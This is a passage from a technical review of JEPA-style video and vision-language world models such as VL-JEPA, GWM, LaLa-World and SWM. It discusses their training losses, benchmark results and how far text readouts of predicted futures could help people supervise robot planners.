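VL-JEPA could collapse too, if its text encoder gave every answer the same embedding. It avoids this with InfoNCE, a loss that compares each prediction with all the answers in the current batch of training examples. For a batch of *B* examples, its usual two-way form is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{\hat s_i\cdot s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\hat s_i\cdot s_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{\hat s_i\cdot s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\hat s_j\cdot s_i/\tau}}\right]$$

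*ŝ* is a predicted embedding and *s* is the embedding of a target answer. Both are scaled to length one, so their dot product measures how closely their directions agree. The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. The first fraction is large when a prediction matches its own answer better than the other answers in the batch, and the second makes the same comparison for an answer against the batch's predictions.

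This loss heavily penalizes collapse. If every embedding were identical, each fraction would be 1/*B* and the loss would be log *B*. For the image stage's batches of about 24,000 examples, that is about 10.1, compared with nearly zero for a model that matches every pair correctly.

InfoNCE treats every other answer in the batch as wrong. If two clips in a batch show someone switching off a lamp and their captions differ only in wording, the loss still pushes the captions' embeddings apart. VL-JEPA trains the text encoder at a twentieth of the learning rate used elsewhere, which limits how far training can change it. In short trial runs, average classification accuracy was 27.3% at this reduced rate, 23.7% at the full rate and 20.0% with the text encoder's weights fixed.

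Chen and colleagues left losses without such comparisons to future work. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) has since used a loss of this kind to train an image encoder together with text. When frozen and connected to two different language models, the encoder did better on three sets of image questions than the other encoders tested. Those systems write their answers word by word, so the result supports the loss more than the idea of predicting answers as embeddings.

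### Two answers with one meaning

Suppose the training answers to the light-switch question are split evenly between "the lamp is turned off" and "room will go dark", which have no words in common. A model that predicts words can do no better than give "the" and "room" a 50% probability each as the first word. The choice of wording alone then adds an average of log 2, about 0.69, to its loss on each answer, even if the model predicts with certainty that the light will go out.

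As a made-up example, the embeddings of the two answers might be arrows of length one, 20 degrees apart. A prediction halfway between them is 10 degrees from each, so its similarity to both is 0.98 out of 1. An answer with another meaning, such as "a fan starts up", might be 80 degrees from the prediction, with a similarity of 0.17. One prediction can therefore be close to both wordings, and the model doesn't need to learn how often people use each.

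This works less well when the possible answers describe different events, such as the cup stopping at the table's edge or falling off. A model that predicts words can assign separate probabilities to "stops" and "falls". A single embedding, like a single predicted latent in V-JEPA 2, has to lie close to one outcome or between the two, and the decoder then writes one sentence from it.

The advantage also depends on the text encoder keeping sentences with different meanings apart. Chen and colleagues tested this with sets of three sentences, in which two correctly describe the same image and the third has a detail changed. The encoder passes if it places the two correct descriptions closer to each other than to the altered one. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. After the first training stage, VL-JEPA's text encoder passed 63.9% of the items in SugarCrepe++, compared with 58.6% for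 the best earlier model. Its score fell to 58.4% after training on questions.

It passed 35.9% and then 34.2% of the spatial items on a second test, VISLA, which is close to guessing. Earlier models did no better. A good decoder can still distinguish sentences whose embeddings are close, but small errors in the predicted embedding could make it confuse them. "The cup is in front of the box" and "the box is in front of the cup" may be such a pair, and the difference matters to someone watching a robot arm.

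Embedding prediction also has the problem Kim and colleagues found with speed, because the predictor isn't trained to include speed when the caption leaves it out.

### The controlled comparison

To find out whether predicting embeddings helps, Chen and colleagues trained two models on the same captions, with the same schedule and a batch size of 128. Both used the same frozen video encoder, with 16 frames per clip. One model predicted embeddings with a 0.5-billion-parameter network. The other followed the PerceptionLM recipe and predicted words with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

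The team tested both models on captioning clips and on classifying the activity in them, using three datasets for each task. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's phrases match those in captions written by people, giving more weight to distinctive phrases. In classification, a model succeeds if the right label is among its top five.

| Training examples | Captions (CIDEr), embeddings | Captions (CIDEr), words | Classification, embeddings | Classification, words |
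|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| 15 million | 14.8 | 7.1 | 41.0% | 27.2% |

The two models perform equally well at first, but the embedding model then improves much faster. Its captioning score is already 14.7 after 5 million examples and barely rises over the next 10 million, while its classification accuracy rises from 35.3% to 41.0%.

The shared encoder was the text-aligned Perception Encoder, not V-JEPA 2. The experiment therefore provides evidence about what a model should predict, but can't show how well V-JEPA's latents suit this approach. The embedding targets also came from a different text encoder than the one used in the final model.

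Chen and colleagues describe the prediction target as the only difference between the two models, but the classification scores probably also reflect the loss. InfoNCE trains a model to pick the right text from a batch of candidates, which closely resembles the classification test. The word model must rank labels by the probability of their wording, which it was not trained to do. A separate trial supports this explanation. With a fixed text encoder, replacing InfoNCE with a loss that only pulls each prediction towards its own target lowered classification accuracy from 23.3% to 16.5% but raised accuracy on image questions from 44.3% to 46.6%.

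The captioning gap is harder to explain in this way, since both models had to produce sentences. But the embedding model's sentences come from a separate decoder, whose training is not part of the comparison. The embedding model has half as many trained parameters only if the decoder is left out, and the two models take about the same time to write text. The runs were also short. They used fifteen million examples, about a sixth of what Assran's team used for the Llama system, and a word model that learns more slowly might catch up with more training.

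No independent team seems to have repeated this comparison. *TrajPred* (2026) adapts the architecture to recognise how surgical instruments touch tissue, which shows that others find the design usable. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) is more relevant because it compares the two kinds of training, though on text alone. It scores each model by how well its representations of texts line up with a vision model's representations of the matching images. The model trained to predict embeddings, using several descriptions of the same web image, scored 0.108, compared with 0.071 for the model trained to predict the next word. With badly chosen pairs of texts, the embedding model scored 0.053, and using 23 times as many images raised this only to 0.063. Predicting embeddings therefore evidently helps only when the paired texts agree in meaning.

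### Classification and retrieval

VL-JEPA names the action in a clip by predicting an embedding and choosing the label whose embedding is nearest. The labels can be any text, so a person can add "cup falls off counter" to the list without retraining, which the Epic-Kitchens probe did not allow. To find a video that fits a description, the model compares the description's embedding with each video's predicted embedding.

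Chen and colleagues tested the model on eight datasets for each task. The table compares it with the largest Perception Encoder, the strongest earlier model in their comparison. Neither model was trained specifically for these datasets.

| Test | Perception Encoder | VL-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 (motions) | 9.0 | 19.3 |
| Epic-Kitchens-100 (current action) | 6.4 | 21.8 |
| EgoExo4D (steps of skilled activities) | 13.6 | 33.2 |
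| COIN, single steps | 29.0 | 47.4 |
| CrossTask, single steps | 40.3 | 64.5 |
| COIN, whole tasks | 86.0 | 79.4 |
| CrossTask, whole tasks | 97.2 | 89.6 |
| Kinetics-400 | 76.4 | 64.8 |
| Average, classification | 44.7 | 52.5 |
| Average, retrieval | 58.1 | 63.7 |

VL-JEPA leads on tasks where the answer depends on movement, but trails when the objects and setting are mostly enough to identify the answer. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results to scale, since VL-JEPA had processed 3.3 billion examples, compared with 86 billion for Perception Encoder.

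Much of the lead seems to come from the video data. VL-JEPA learned from captions of instructional videos, and COIN and CrossTask also consist of instructional videos. The preprint's model, which had the same design but less video training, averaged 46.4 in classification and 58.4 in retrieval, where it beat Perception Encoder by only 0.3 points. *Action100M* also reports that action recognition clearly improved when training moved from single images to video.

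After the second training stage, average classification accuracy rises to 75.4%. The training data by then included examples from the same field as the tests, so this result no longer measures accuracy on unfamiliar material.

### Questions and actions answered by the nearest match

The model also answers questions by choosing among candidates. The text encoder computes an embedding for each possible answer, and the model selects the answer whose embedding is nearest to the one it predicted, without using the decoder. The questions in all four datasets are about still images.

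| Dataset | What it asks | VL-JEPA | Highest score in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | Objects and their relations | 61.5 | 66.6 (InternVL-Chat, 13 billion) |
| TallyQA | How many objects there are | 69.9 | 76.8 (PaliGemma, 3 billion) |
| POPE | Whether an object is present | 85.7 | 87.5 (SmolVLM, 2 billion) |
| POPEv2 | Whether an object is present | 86.3 | 91.3 (Qwen2-VL, 2 billion) |

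VL-JEPA has 1.6 billion parameters and comes close to larger models, but it doesn't have the best score on any of the four benchmarks, and most of the other models date from 2023 and 2024. The POPE result is the most useful for judging a readout, because half of the questions name an object that is not in the picture. Some of these absent objects usually appear alongside the visible ones, so a model that answered from its language prior would often be wrong. VL-JEPA's score of 85.7% means that its predicted embedding depends on the image, at least for whether an object is present.

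The paper also tests VL-JEPA on WorldPrediction-WM, which is described as a test of "world modeling". The model receives one image from before an action and one from after it, and has to choose which of four video clips shows the action. VL-JEPA combines the two images into one embedding and picks the clip with the nearest embedding. It was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 57.0% for Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters and 55.6% for Gemini 2. Gemini 2 and the other models tested on text alone received captions written by Qwen2.5-VL instead of the images.

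WorldPrediction-WM tests whether a model can identify the action that led to a given outcome, whereas a person approving a robot's plan needs to know what outcome a given action will lead to. A model can do well on the test by recognising that an empty pan and a fried egg belong with a clip of cooking, even if it can't predict where a pushed cup will end up.

### Writing only when the scene changes

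A live camera shows the same activity for seconds at a time, so a system that writes a caption every second mostly repeats itself. With selective decoding, VL-JEPA can compute a new embedding for each short stretch of video but run the decoder only when the embedding has changed substantially.

Chen and colleagues tested VL-JEPA on 218 EgoExo4D videos, averaging six minutes and about 143 human descriptions each. A clustering program divided each video's sequence of embeddings into segments within which they changed little, and the decoder wrote one description per segment. The researchers compared each human description with the generated one nearest in time. Decoding by segment, once every 2.85 seconds on average, matched the quality of decoding every second. For a six-minute video, that means about 126 descriptions instead of 360. Averaging the embeddings within a segment before decoding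 improved the descriptions further.

The saving applies only to the decoder, since the encoder and predictor still have to run continuously. The experiment was also easier than live use because it decoded at the midpoint of each segment, which can't be located until the segment ends. For live video, the team suggests decoding when the embeddings within a short window vary by more than a set threshold, but they report no results for this.

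### What a person could read from the embedding

The stream of embeddings could be useful for supervision even when nobody reads it as text. A program could detect when the embedding moves away from that of "the hand is pushing the cup" and stop the arm or call a person. That person could ask further questions about the same clip. Each question requires another run of the predictor, which can reuse the encoder's latents.

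How well this works depends on whether a dangerous change moves the embedding far enough. A cup that slides two centimetres closer to the edge might barely affect it, because the text encoder separates spatial descriptions poorly. A steady embedding therefore doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

The language prior can influence the text through the predictor, which receives the question and has trained on 25 million answered ones. The predictor can learn that flipping a switch usually makes a room go dark, and predict the embedding of that answer while making little use of the video. Starting from Llama's weights adds only modestly to this effect, since the predictor scored just 1.9 points lower on image questions in a trial without them. But any network can learn such patterns from the questions themselves.

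The decoder can also add details that the predicted embedding doesn't contain. Suppose the embedding represents little more than "a cup falls". The decoder might write "a white cup falls off the wooden table", because cups in its training texts are often white and tables often wooden. None of the experiments would reveal this. The question-answering and classification tests bypass the decoder, and CIDEr compares its captions with what people wrote about the video, so an invented detail that happens to be right even raises the score. A person can avoid such additions by skipping the decoder and checking which of their own sentences is nearest to the embedding, such as "the cup falls" or "the cup stays on the table", but this works only for outcomes they have thought of.

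## Planners that judge predicted futures by language

A robot planner can automatically compare predicted outcomes with an instruction, much as a person can compare VL-JEPA's predicted embedding with their own sentences. The planner predicts the outcomes of several candidate movements and carries out the one whose outcome fits the instruction best. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) built such a planner, called GWM, in *Grounded World Model*.

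*LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) writes the proposed actions as sentences, which lets a language model do the planning. *Semantic World Models* (Berg, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model (SWM) to answer questions about the outcome of proposed actions. The planner then looks for actions that produce the desired answers.

| System | Text that goes in | What comes out | What a person can read |
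|---|---|---|---|
| GWM | An instruction | A similarity score for each candidate plan | The instruction and a number |
| LaLa-World | The candidate actions | A cost for each candidate plan | The actions and a number |
| SWM | Questions about the outcome | The probability of each answer | Answers to the questions asked |

None of these systems predicts V-JEPA latents, but they show how useful text about a predicted future can be to a planner.

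### A prediction space trained with text

Like V-JEPA 2-AC, GWM predicts latents, but its latents are those of Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a model trained to find videos that match a text. This model has an encoder and a pooler, which compresses either a clip's latents or a text into a single embedding. Li and colleagues call the pooler the "readout", which can be confusing because it produces no text. A clip and a sentence that describes it get similar embeddings.

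To choose a movement, GWM works as follows.

1. A separate program proposes candidate movements.
2. For each candidate, a renderer draws the robot arm at five future moments, from the camera's viewpoint and on a black background. The encoder processes these drawings together with the current camera frame.
3. The predictor turns the result into predicted latents for the clip that the camera would record if the robot made this movement.
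4. The pooler compresses the predicted latents into one embedding. It also computes an embedding of the instruction, with the current frame as context.
5. The planner picks the candidate whose embedding is most similar to the instruction's.

As a cost to minimise, this is

$$C(a) = -\big\langle B\big(P(E(o, R(a)))\big),\; B\big(\ell, E(o)\big)\big\rangle$$

Here *a* is the candidate movement, *R* the renderer, *o* the current frame and ℓ the instruction. *E* is the encoder, *P* the predictor and *B* the pooler. The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which measures similarity as in VL-JEPA's loss.

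Li's team trained only the predictor, using recordings of robot movements without captions or instructions. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted latents and the encoder's latents for the real clip. The predictor learns nothing about language, but it predicts in a space that earlier training connected to language. V-JEPA's latents have no such connection, which is why V-JEPA 2-AC needs a photograph of the goal.

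### The oracle test

This kind of planner can fail because the predictor forecasts the wrong future or because the pooler cannot match the right future to the instruction. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues also ran the planner with the true future latents in place of the predicted ones, a version they call the oracle.

The test took place in WISER, a simulation with a robot arm, four cubes and three printed pictures on a table. Each instruction names a cube and a picture, sometimes indirectly, as in putting a cube on "the fast food chain known for the golden arches". The 288 test tasks have new pictures, wordings and cube colours but need the same twelve arm motions as the 288 training tasks. Once a second, the planner retrieves twelve recorded motions that fit the arm's current position, scores them and follows the best one. The recordings already contain the right motion, so the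 planner only has to identify it.

| What the planner scored | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True future latents (oracle) | 90% | 93% |
| Predicted latents (GWM) | 92% | 87% |
| Predicted embedding, without latents for each patch | 92% | 61% |
| Predicted latents, actions given as numbers | 74% | 24% |
| Generated video, encoded afterwards | 15% | 17% |
| The predictor's input, with no prediction | 8% | 9% |

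GWM completed 87% of the test tasks, 6 percentage points below the oracle. Without the predictor, the planner did about as well as choosing at random among twelve candidates, which would succeed 8.3% of the time. Each task was run once, so chance could easily shift the 87% by two points in either direction. GWM did slightly better than the oracle on the training tasks, so the oracle is not a strict upper limit.

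A language prior can't explain the 87%, because the instruction, the current frame and the pooler are the same for all twelve candidates. Only the predicted latents differ, so whatever separates the right candidate from the others must come from them. The pooler had never been trained on predicted latents, and these may mislead a language model that learned from observed ones. In GWM, switching from true to predicted latents lowers the score by only six points, although ranking twelve candidates is easier than describing one.

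The version without a predictor is of limited use as a control because it gives the pooler a clip of a robot arm floating on a black background, which is unlike anything in ordinary training videos. A better control would paste the drawn arm into the current frame and leave the cubes where they are. If that version did well, the planner would only need to see which cube and picture the arm approaches, and the predicted motion of the cubes would hardly matter.

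The result depends heavily on the embedding model. With WeMM-Embedding, a model of similar size from another developer, GWM completed 76% of the test tasks and the oracle 88%. The gap between them doubles to 12 points, so predictions in this space lose more of the information the pooler uses. With a smaller Qwen3-VL-Embedding model of 2 billion parameters, even the oracle completed only 33%. With Perception Encoder, the text-aligned encoder that Assran and colleagues compared with V-JEPA 2, the oracle completed none. Training an encoder with text evidently doesn't guarantee that its embeddings will distinguish similar robot movements.

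The version that predicted a single embedding resembles VL-JEPA, but its embedding represents a clip instead of an answer. This version matched GWM on the training tasks but fell to 61% on new ones. Most of the loss came from missing the destination. It grasped the right cube in 91% of the test tasks but reached the destination in 66%, compared with GWM's 88%. Li's team thinks that separate latents preserve more of the scene's layout, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

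The low result for generated video is weaker evidence about predicting pixels in general. Li and colleagues trained DreamDojo, a video generator that takes robot actions as input, on the same 1,728 demonstrations. Its videos looked plausible but did not follow the commanded actions, so the twelve clips were nearly the same after encoding. A generator that followed the actions might do much better. Still, this failure is easy to miss, because a person watching one of the videos would have found nothing wrong with it.

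The planner's success also depends on how the instruction is worded. For the 87% result, a program split each instruction into a picking part and a placing part, and switched to the placing part once the gripper held the cube. The planner completed 73% when given the full instruction as one sentence.

### Recognising the object and predicting the outcome

Li and colleagues then trained a larger-scale version on Droid and on simulated recordings, and tested it on scenes not used in training. In one test, three cubes surround the closed gripper, and the instruction is to push a cube of a given colour. The cross-entropy method searches for the end point of the push, guided only by the similarity score. Of the 300 selected pushes, none moved the wrong cube, but only 153 moved the named cube by at least 3 cm.

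In the full robot system, the score determines only which object the robot picks up, and a separate network chooses the grasp. In a simulated test with 14 instructions, including "neither a toy nor a container", GWM succeeded in all 70 trials. With a camera on the opposite side, it succeeded in 65. On a real Franka arm, it completed 55 of 60 picking and placing steps, compared with 52 for a planner that uses a large vision-language model to identify the objects.

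These results show that the similarity score can identify which object a movement involves. They provide much less evidence that it can tell a firm grasp from one that will slip, which someone approving the movement also needs to know.

The simulated test also included V-JEPA 2-AC, with the same 16 candidate movements but a goal image instead of the instruction. Of 70 trials, it succeeded in the 25 where the target was the bowl or the green bin and failed in all the others. It seems to have selected these two objects whatever the goal image showed, possibly because small objects such as the banana and the cube contribute little to its energy. The test was also harder than V-JEPA 2-AC's original experiments, because the model had to predict whole movements instead of a single step.

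### Why a similarity score is a weak readout

GWM compares many predicted futures with one sentence, so its success doesn't show that the same scores can identify which of many sentences best describes one future. For such a readout, a person would write several sentences, compare each with the predicted latents of the chosen plan, and take the most similar one as a description of what will happen.

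To show the difference, suppose a planner considers two pushes, one that leaves the cup at the table's edge and one that knocks it to the floor, with these invented similarities:

| Sentence | Cup at the edge | Cup on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| "The cup stands at the edge of the table" | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| "The cup lies on the floor" | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Each sentence is most similar to the right future, so a planner would make no mistake with either one as its instruction. But for the push that knocks the cup down, the wrong sentence has the higher score, 0.47 against 0.44. The first sentence simply has higher scores overall, perhaps because videos of cups on tables are common. Any such table of scores splits into three parts:

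$$s(f, \ell) = \alpha(\ell) + \beta(f) + \gamma(f, \ell)$$

Here α depends only on the sentence ℓ, β only on the future *f*, and γ on how well the two match. When a planner compares futures for one instruction, α is the same for all of them and doesn't affect the ranking. When a person compares sentences for one future, α varies, so a sentence can score highest because of its wording even if another matches the future better. Someone could estimate α by scoring each sentence against many unrelated clips and then subtract it, but Li and colleagues did not need to do this for planning.

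Even a perfectly corrected score ranks only the sentences on the list, and that list, like the fixed labels of Epic-Kitchens, can omit what matters. If the push tips the cup over at the table's edge and it spills without falling off, one of the two sentences still ranks first, and the ranking doesn't show that both are wrong.

A minimum score might catch some of these cases, since an outcome that fits no sentence should have low similarity to all of them. However, GWM only ranks its candidates, and its scores look poorly suited to a threshold. For the instruction to pick up "the yellow object", the banana led the next-best object by 0.105 from one camera. From the opposite camera, where the gripper's shadow fell on the banana, a wrong object led by 0.002. In another test, the instruction called for the smallest cabinet's drawer, but GWM opened the middle cabinet's. The wrong drawer led by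 0.022, more than the right object's lead in four of the fourteen tasks that GWM solved completely. The two leads are computed slightly differently, but they suggest that a clear lead doesn't guarantee a correct match.

### Actions written as sentences

A planner can turn an instruction into latents instead of comparing it with predicted futures. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* uses one predictor both to predict the next latent from an action and to predict subgoal latents from an instruction. For a subgoal, the predictor also takes a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the task is complete, and it predicts what the scene's latent should be at that point. The planner then looks for actions whose rollout passes close to these subgoals. Everything the system derives from the instruction is an array of numbers, so this use of language makes the system easier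 to command but no easier to inspect.

LaLa-World uses language to describe actions. Different robots and simulations describe actions with different sets of numbers, so a pair such as 2 and 4 may mean distances in one dataset and forces in another. Song and colleagues convert these numbers into sentences such as "move 2 left and 4 up", which lets them train a single predictor on seven sets of recordings. They also train it on captioned videos and pairs of edited images, with text that describes what changes. The predictor is the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 language model. It reads the action sentence and the latents of recent frames and computes the latent of the next frame. The encoder is a frozen DINOv2 or DINOv3 network trained without text, so it is closer to the encoder in V-JEPA 2-AC than GWM's is.

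Because the actions are sentences, a general-purpose language model can do the search. It receives the current image and a goal image and writes several plans, each a sequence of sentences like "move 0.6 left and 1.7 down". LaLa-World predicts where each plan leads and returns the squared distance between the last predicted latent and the latent of the goal image. The language model uses these distances to revise its plans. After up to three rounds, the plan with the smallest distance is sent to the robot or simulator.

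Song's team tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in this role. The table gives success rates, with the number of rollouts per task in parentheses. Wall and PointMaze are simulated navigation tasks, and in the RoboCasa task a simulated arm must reach a position. The Droid column gives a score for the planned actions instead of a success rate.

| Planner | Wall | PointMaze | RoboCasa | Droid (score) |
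|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 95.8% (9,000) | 56.2% (9,000) | 40.6% (54,000) | 40.2 (4,500) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% (90) | 31.2% (90) | 53.1% (80) | 36.2 (40) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.3% (8) | 26.1% (24) | 17.4% (96) | 44.7 (48) |

The language models needed between 8 and 96 rollouts, compared with 4,500 to 54,000 for the cross-entropy method. These counts leave out the computation used by the language model itself, which is far larger than LaLa-World's predictor. Both language models succeeded much less often than the cross-entropy method on PointMaze, where the sentences specify forces instead of distances. Claude Opus 5's lead on RoboCasa could be due to chance, because the cross-entropy method's result there has a standard error of 8.7 points.

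The comparison also can't show how much the language models relied on the predictions, because it includes no run without the world model. On Wall, GPT-6 Astra wrote eight plans in a single round, so it received no costs before writing them, and LaLa-World only selected one of the eight. A language model shown the start and the goal might have found a good plan by itself.

Song and colleagues call this arrangement "communicable world modeling", but LaLa-World takes in sentences and returns only one number per plan. The language model never receives the predicted latents, or a picture or description of them. A person who reads the exchange learns which movements the language model proposed and how LaLa-World ranked them, which is roughly what V-JEPA 2-AC's records already contain. If that person asked the language model what would happen to the cup, it would give its own forecast, as with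 the Llama system, rather than report LaLa-World's prediction.

### Checking that the words make a difference

A predictor that receives sentences could ignore them, just as a language model can ignore latents. Song's team tested this by changing the words and keeping everything else the same. They measured

$$S(z) = 1 - \frac{\lVert \hat e_{t+1}(z) - e_{t+1}\rVert_2}{\lVert e_t - e_{t+1}\rVert_2}$$

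where *z* is the action sentence, *e* an observed latent and *ê* the predicted one. The score is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction that nothing changes. If the sentence has "right" where the arm actually moved left, a predictor that uses the words should predict a movement in the wrong direction, and its score may become negative.

The predictor based on Qwen3.5 came closest to this pattern. One based on Nemotron, another language model, reached almost the same prediction error on held-out data, but its score hardly changed when the team reversed the direction words. A low error doesn't prove that a predictor follows the actions it receives. Any text readout of the Nemotron predictor's output would have the same fault, so even one that described the predicted latents perfectly could be useless for comparing a push to the left with a push to the right.

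Adding captioned videos and edited images to the training data made the predictor less dependent on exact wording. When Song and colleagues replaced phrases such as "move the gripper" with "shift the robot hand", the average score fell from 59.3 to 52.5 for a predictor trained only on robot and simulation data, but only from 61.6 to 61.0 for one trained with the added data.

The experiments also give an idea of how much information is lost when actions are described in ordinary prose. In one version, the program replaced all distances with "slightly", "far" or no qualifier. Success fell from 95.8% to 83.3% on Wall, and from 81.2% to 4.2% on Push-T, where the agent has to push a block into an exact position. The robot still moved by exact amounts, and only the predictor's input became vaguer. For tasks like Push-T, "push the block slightly left" is too vague for either a predictor or a person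 reading the plan to work out where the block will end up.

### Answers that determine the choice

SWM comes closest to producing text about the future that a person can read. It takes the current image, a proposed sequence of actions and a question such as "Is the red star touching the blue cube?", and answers for the moment after the actions. It doesn't predict an image or a latent first. Berg and colleagues built it from PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters and a SigLIP encoder. They added one table of weights that converts each action into an input for the language model, and trained the whole system.

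The training data came from two simulations. In LangTable, a peg pushes coloured blocks around a table, and in OGBench, a robot arm grasps and stacks cubes. For each recorded moment, a program picked four later moments up to 20 steps (two seconds) ahead and used the objects' positions in the simulator to generate questions and answers. There were ten types of question for LangTable and six for OGBench, each in several wordings. The recordings included expert demonstrations and random or unskilled movements. Since most blocks don't touch each other most of the time, the team balanced the answers so the model couldn't do well by always answering "no".

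On new expert demonstrations, SWM answered 92.9% of the questions correctly in LangTable and 96.9% in OGBench. With unfamiliar block colours or backgrounds, accuracy fell to about 88% in both. Training without the unskilled movements lowered LangTable accuracy from 92.9% to 91.3%, so SWM benefits from examples of actions that achieve nothing.

For planning, Berg and colleagues turn each task into questions with desired answers and weights. The value of an action sequence is

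$$V(S, a_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} W_i\; p\big(A_i^{*} \mid S, a_{1:n}, Q_i\big)$$

Here *S* is the current image, the *a*s are the actions, *Q* is a question, *A*\* the desired answer and *W* the question's weight. For the task of pushing one block against another, the questions are whether the blocks are touching (weight 0.8) and whether they are closer together (weight 0.2). If SWM gives "yes" probabilities of 0.70 and 0.95 for one push, its value is 0.75. A push that only brings the blocks closer, with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90, has a value of 0.26. The planner also adds up the values after shorter parts of the sequence, which favours plans that succeed early.

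For simple tasks, the planner uses a random search similar to the cross-entropy method. With 192 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, it succeeded in 100% of attempts at touching a block and at separating blocks, and in 97% of attempts at reaching a cube. Judging by the team's timing of a smaller search, a search of this size takes more than three minutes for each short stretch of movement. For harder tasks, the planner therefore starts with actions suggested by a base policy, a network that imitates expert demonstrations. It then computes how small changes to each action would affect the value and adjusts the actions accordingly.

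The table gives average success rates over 50 attempts per task. The video planner first generates the future frame, and SWM then answers the questions about it.

| Tasks | Base policy | Video planner | SWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push one block to another (5 tasks) | 14.4% | 45.2% | 81.6% |
| Stack one cube on another (3 tasks) | 45.3% | 46.7% | 76.0% |
| Two pushes in sequence (4 tasks) | 4.0% | 4.0% | 56.0% |

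The gain over the base policy shows that SWM's answers depend on the proposed actions. If they depended only on the image and the question, every action sequence would have the same value, and planning could not improve on the starting suggestion. In three pushing tasks, the planner succeeded in 46% to 58% of attempts from a random start. The cause of the lead over the video planner is less clear, because that planner drew samples instead of adjusting the actions directly, and it needed so much compute that it was limited to 16 samples per round.

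SWM's planner chooses actions based on the probability of "yes", so a person can read the same quantity that the planner uses. A description added to V-JEPA 2-AC after planning would not affect the robot's movement, even if the description were wrong.

The answers can still be wrong, and planning makes wrong answers more likely to matter because the planner searches for actions that get a confident "yes", whether or not it is correct. If SWM wrongly gave a very high probability of success to one in a hundred useless action sequences, a search through 5,760 sequences could include dozens of these errors, each competing with the sequences that work. The accuracy of about 93% was measured on expert demonstrations that were not selected for SWM's answers, so accuracy may well be lower on the sequences the planner picks. In the hardest stacking task, 38% of attempts failed even though the planner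 had chosen the actions for their high predicted probability of success.

Only the answers to questions in the task's list affect the planner's decisions. A person could also ask whether the green cube will move, and SWM would answer, but that answer would not change which actions the planner chooses. SWM also handles each question separately, so its answers could contradict each other. For example, it could answer that two blocks will touch and also that they will not get closer together.

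SWM's training questions also cover a limited range of outcomes. Berg and colleagues give "Did the red cube tip over?" as an example of what a world model should be able to answer, but none of the sixteen types of training question is about tipping. SWM might be able to answer it using PaliGemma's general knowledge, and it did handle new wordings of familiar questions, but the tests don't cover new kinds of outcome. Every answer is "yes" or "no", so a person still has to think of an accident before asking about it.

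A language model can help write the questions. When GPT-5.1 wrote them for the tasks with two pushes, average success was 50%, compared with 56% for the team's own questions. A language model could also suggest questions about accidents. Outside a simulator, the training answers would have to come from a model as well. Berg's team tested Gemini Embodied Reasoning, a vision-language model for robotics, on a small set of hand-labelled questions about Droid recordings, and it answered 87% correctly. At that rate, about one in eight training answers would be wrong.

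Questions that the planner did not optimise are a better check on one of SWM's plans than those it did. The planner chose the plan because it predicted a high probability that the blocks would touch, so that probability adds little reassurance. However, the same network answers the other questions and may misjudge where the push leads in the same way.

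## How to test whether a text readout reports the predicted future

SWM computes its answers directly from the image, the actions and the question, so it has no separate prediction to compare them with. V-JEPA 2-AC does make a separate prediction, and text describing that prediction could be inaccurate.

No published experiment appears to turn a JEPA's predictions for proposed actions into sentences. Song and colleagues describe the actions in words, but their world model predicts latents, which the planner only compares with the goal. *V-JEPA Policy* passes its predictor's features to a network that generates movements. *ThinkJEPA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses features from Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, to guide a V-JEPA predictor, but doesn't turn the predictions into text. Another network converts the predicted latents into the path of a person's hand.

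### The closest experiment

In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) produced sentences from predicted latents, but they used a different kind of world model. Their system, FOREWARN, supervises a robot controller that has learned several ways to do a task and sometimes picks a bad one, such as putting its gripper inside a cup of water it is about to serve.

1. The controller proposes several movements.
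2. DreamerV3, the world model, predicts the latents that would follow each movement.
3. A single layer of weights converts these latents into inputs for Llama 3.2, which has 11 billion parameters. They replace the image inputs that Llama normally receives.
4. Llama describes each predicted outcome in words, and then uses the descriptions to choose the movement that best fits the instruction.

The team trained DreamerV3 on demonstrations and on the controller's successes and failures, then froze it and trained the layer of weights together with Llama. FOREWARN did over 30% better than the unsupervised controller and about 40% better than approaches in which a vision-language model had to predict and judge the outcomes by itself.

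This shows that text about predicted latents can help a robot choose what to do. It is weaker evidence about JEPAs because DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct images, so its latents have to keep visual detail that a JEPA may drop. A person can also decode DreamerV3's latents into a picture to check the text.

The training also favours accuracy over faithfulness, because Wu's team trained Llama to describe the robot's real behaviour from the world model's latents. Suppose DreamerV3 often predicts a firm grasp in cases where the cup slips. If the training descriptions mention the slip, Llama can learn to write "the cup slips" for latents that encode a firm grasp. This correction is useful for choosing a movement, but it hides the error from someone who wants to know what the world model predicted.

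*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a vision-language model narrates the observations that a world model predicts. Over very short periods, the outcomes of different movements often look the same to the model that judges them. The system therefore extends the prediction by feeding the last predicted observation back to the controller, which proposes the next movement. A test of V-JEPA 2-AC would also need rollouts long enough for good and bad plans to look different.

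### Four ways a readout can fail

Suppose a plan will push a cup off the table. A person asks whether the cup will fall, and the readout is "No, it stays on the table." There are four possible causes:

- **The predictor is wrong.** The predicted latent encodes a standing cup, so the readout is faithful but inaccurate.
- **The latent omits the fact.** It may encode where the arm ends up but not whether the cup is still on the table.
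- **The language model ignores or misreads the fact.** This happened with speed when Kim and colleagues trained a system on captions and questions without counterfactual examples. A probe could recover the speed, but the system's answers were at chance.
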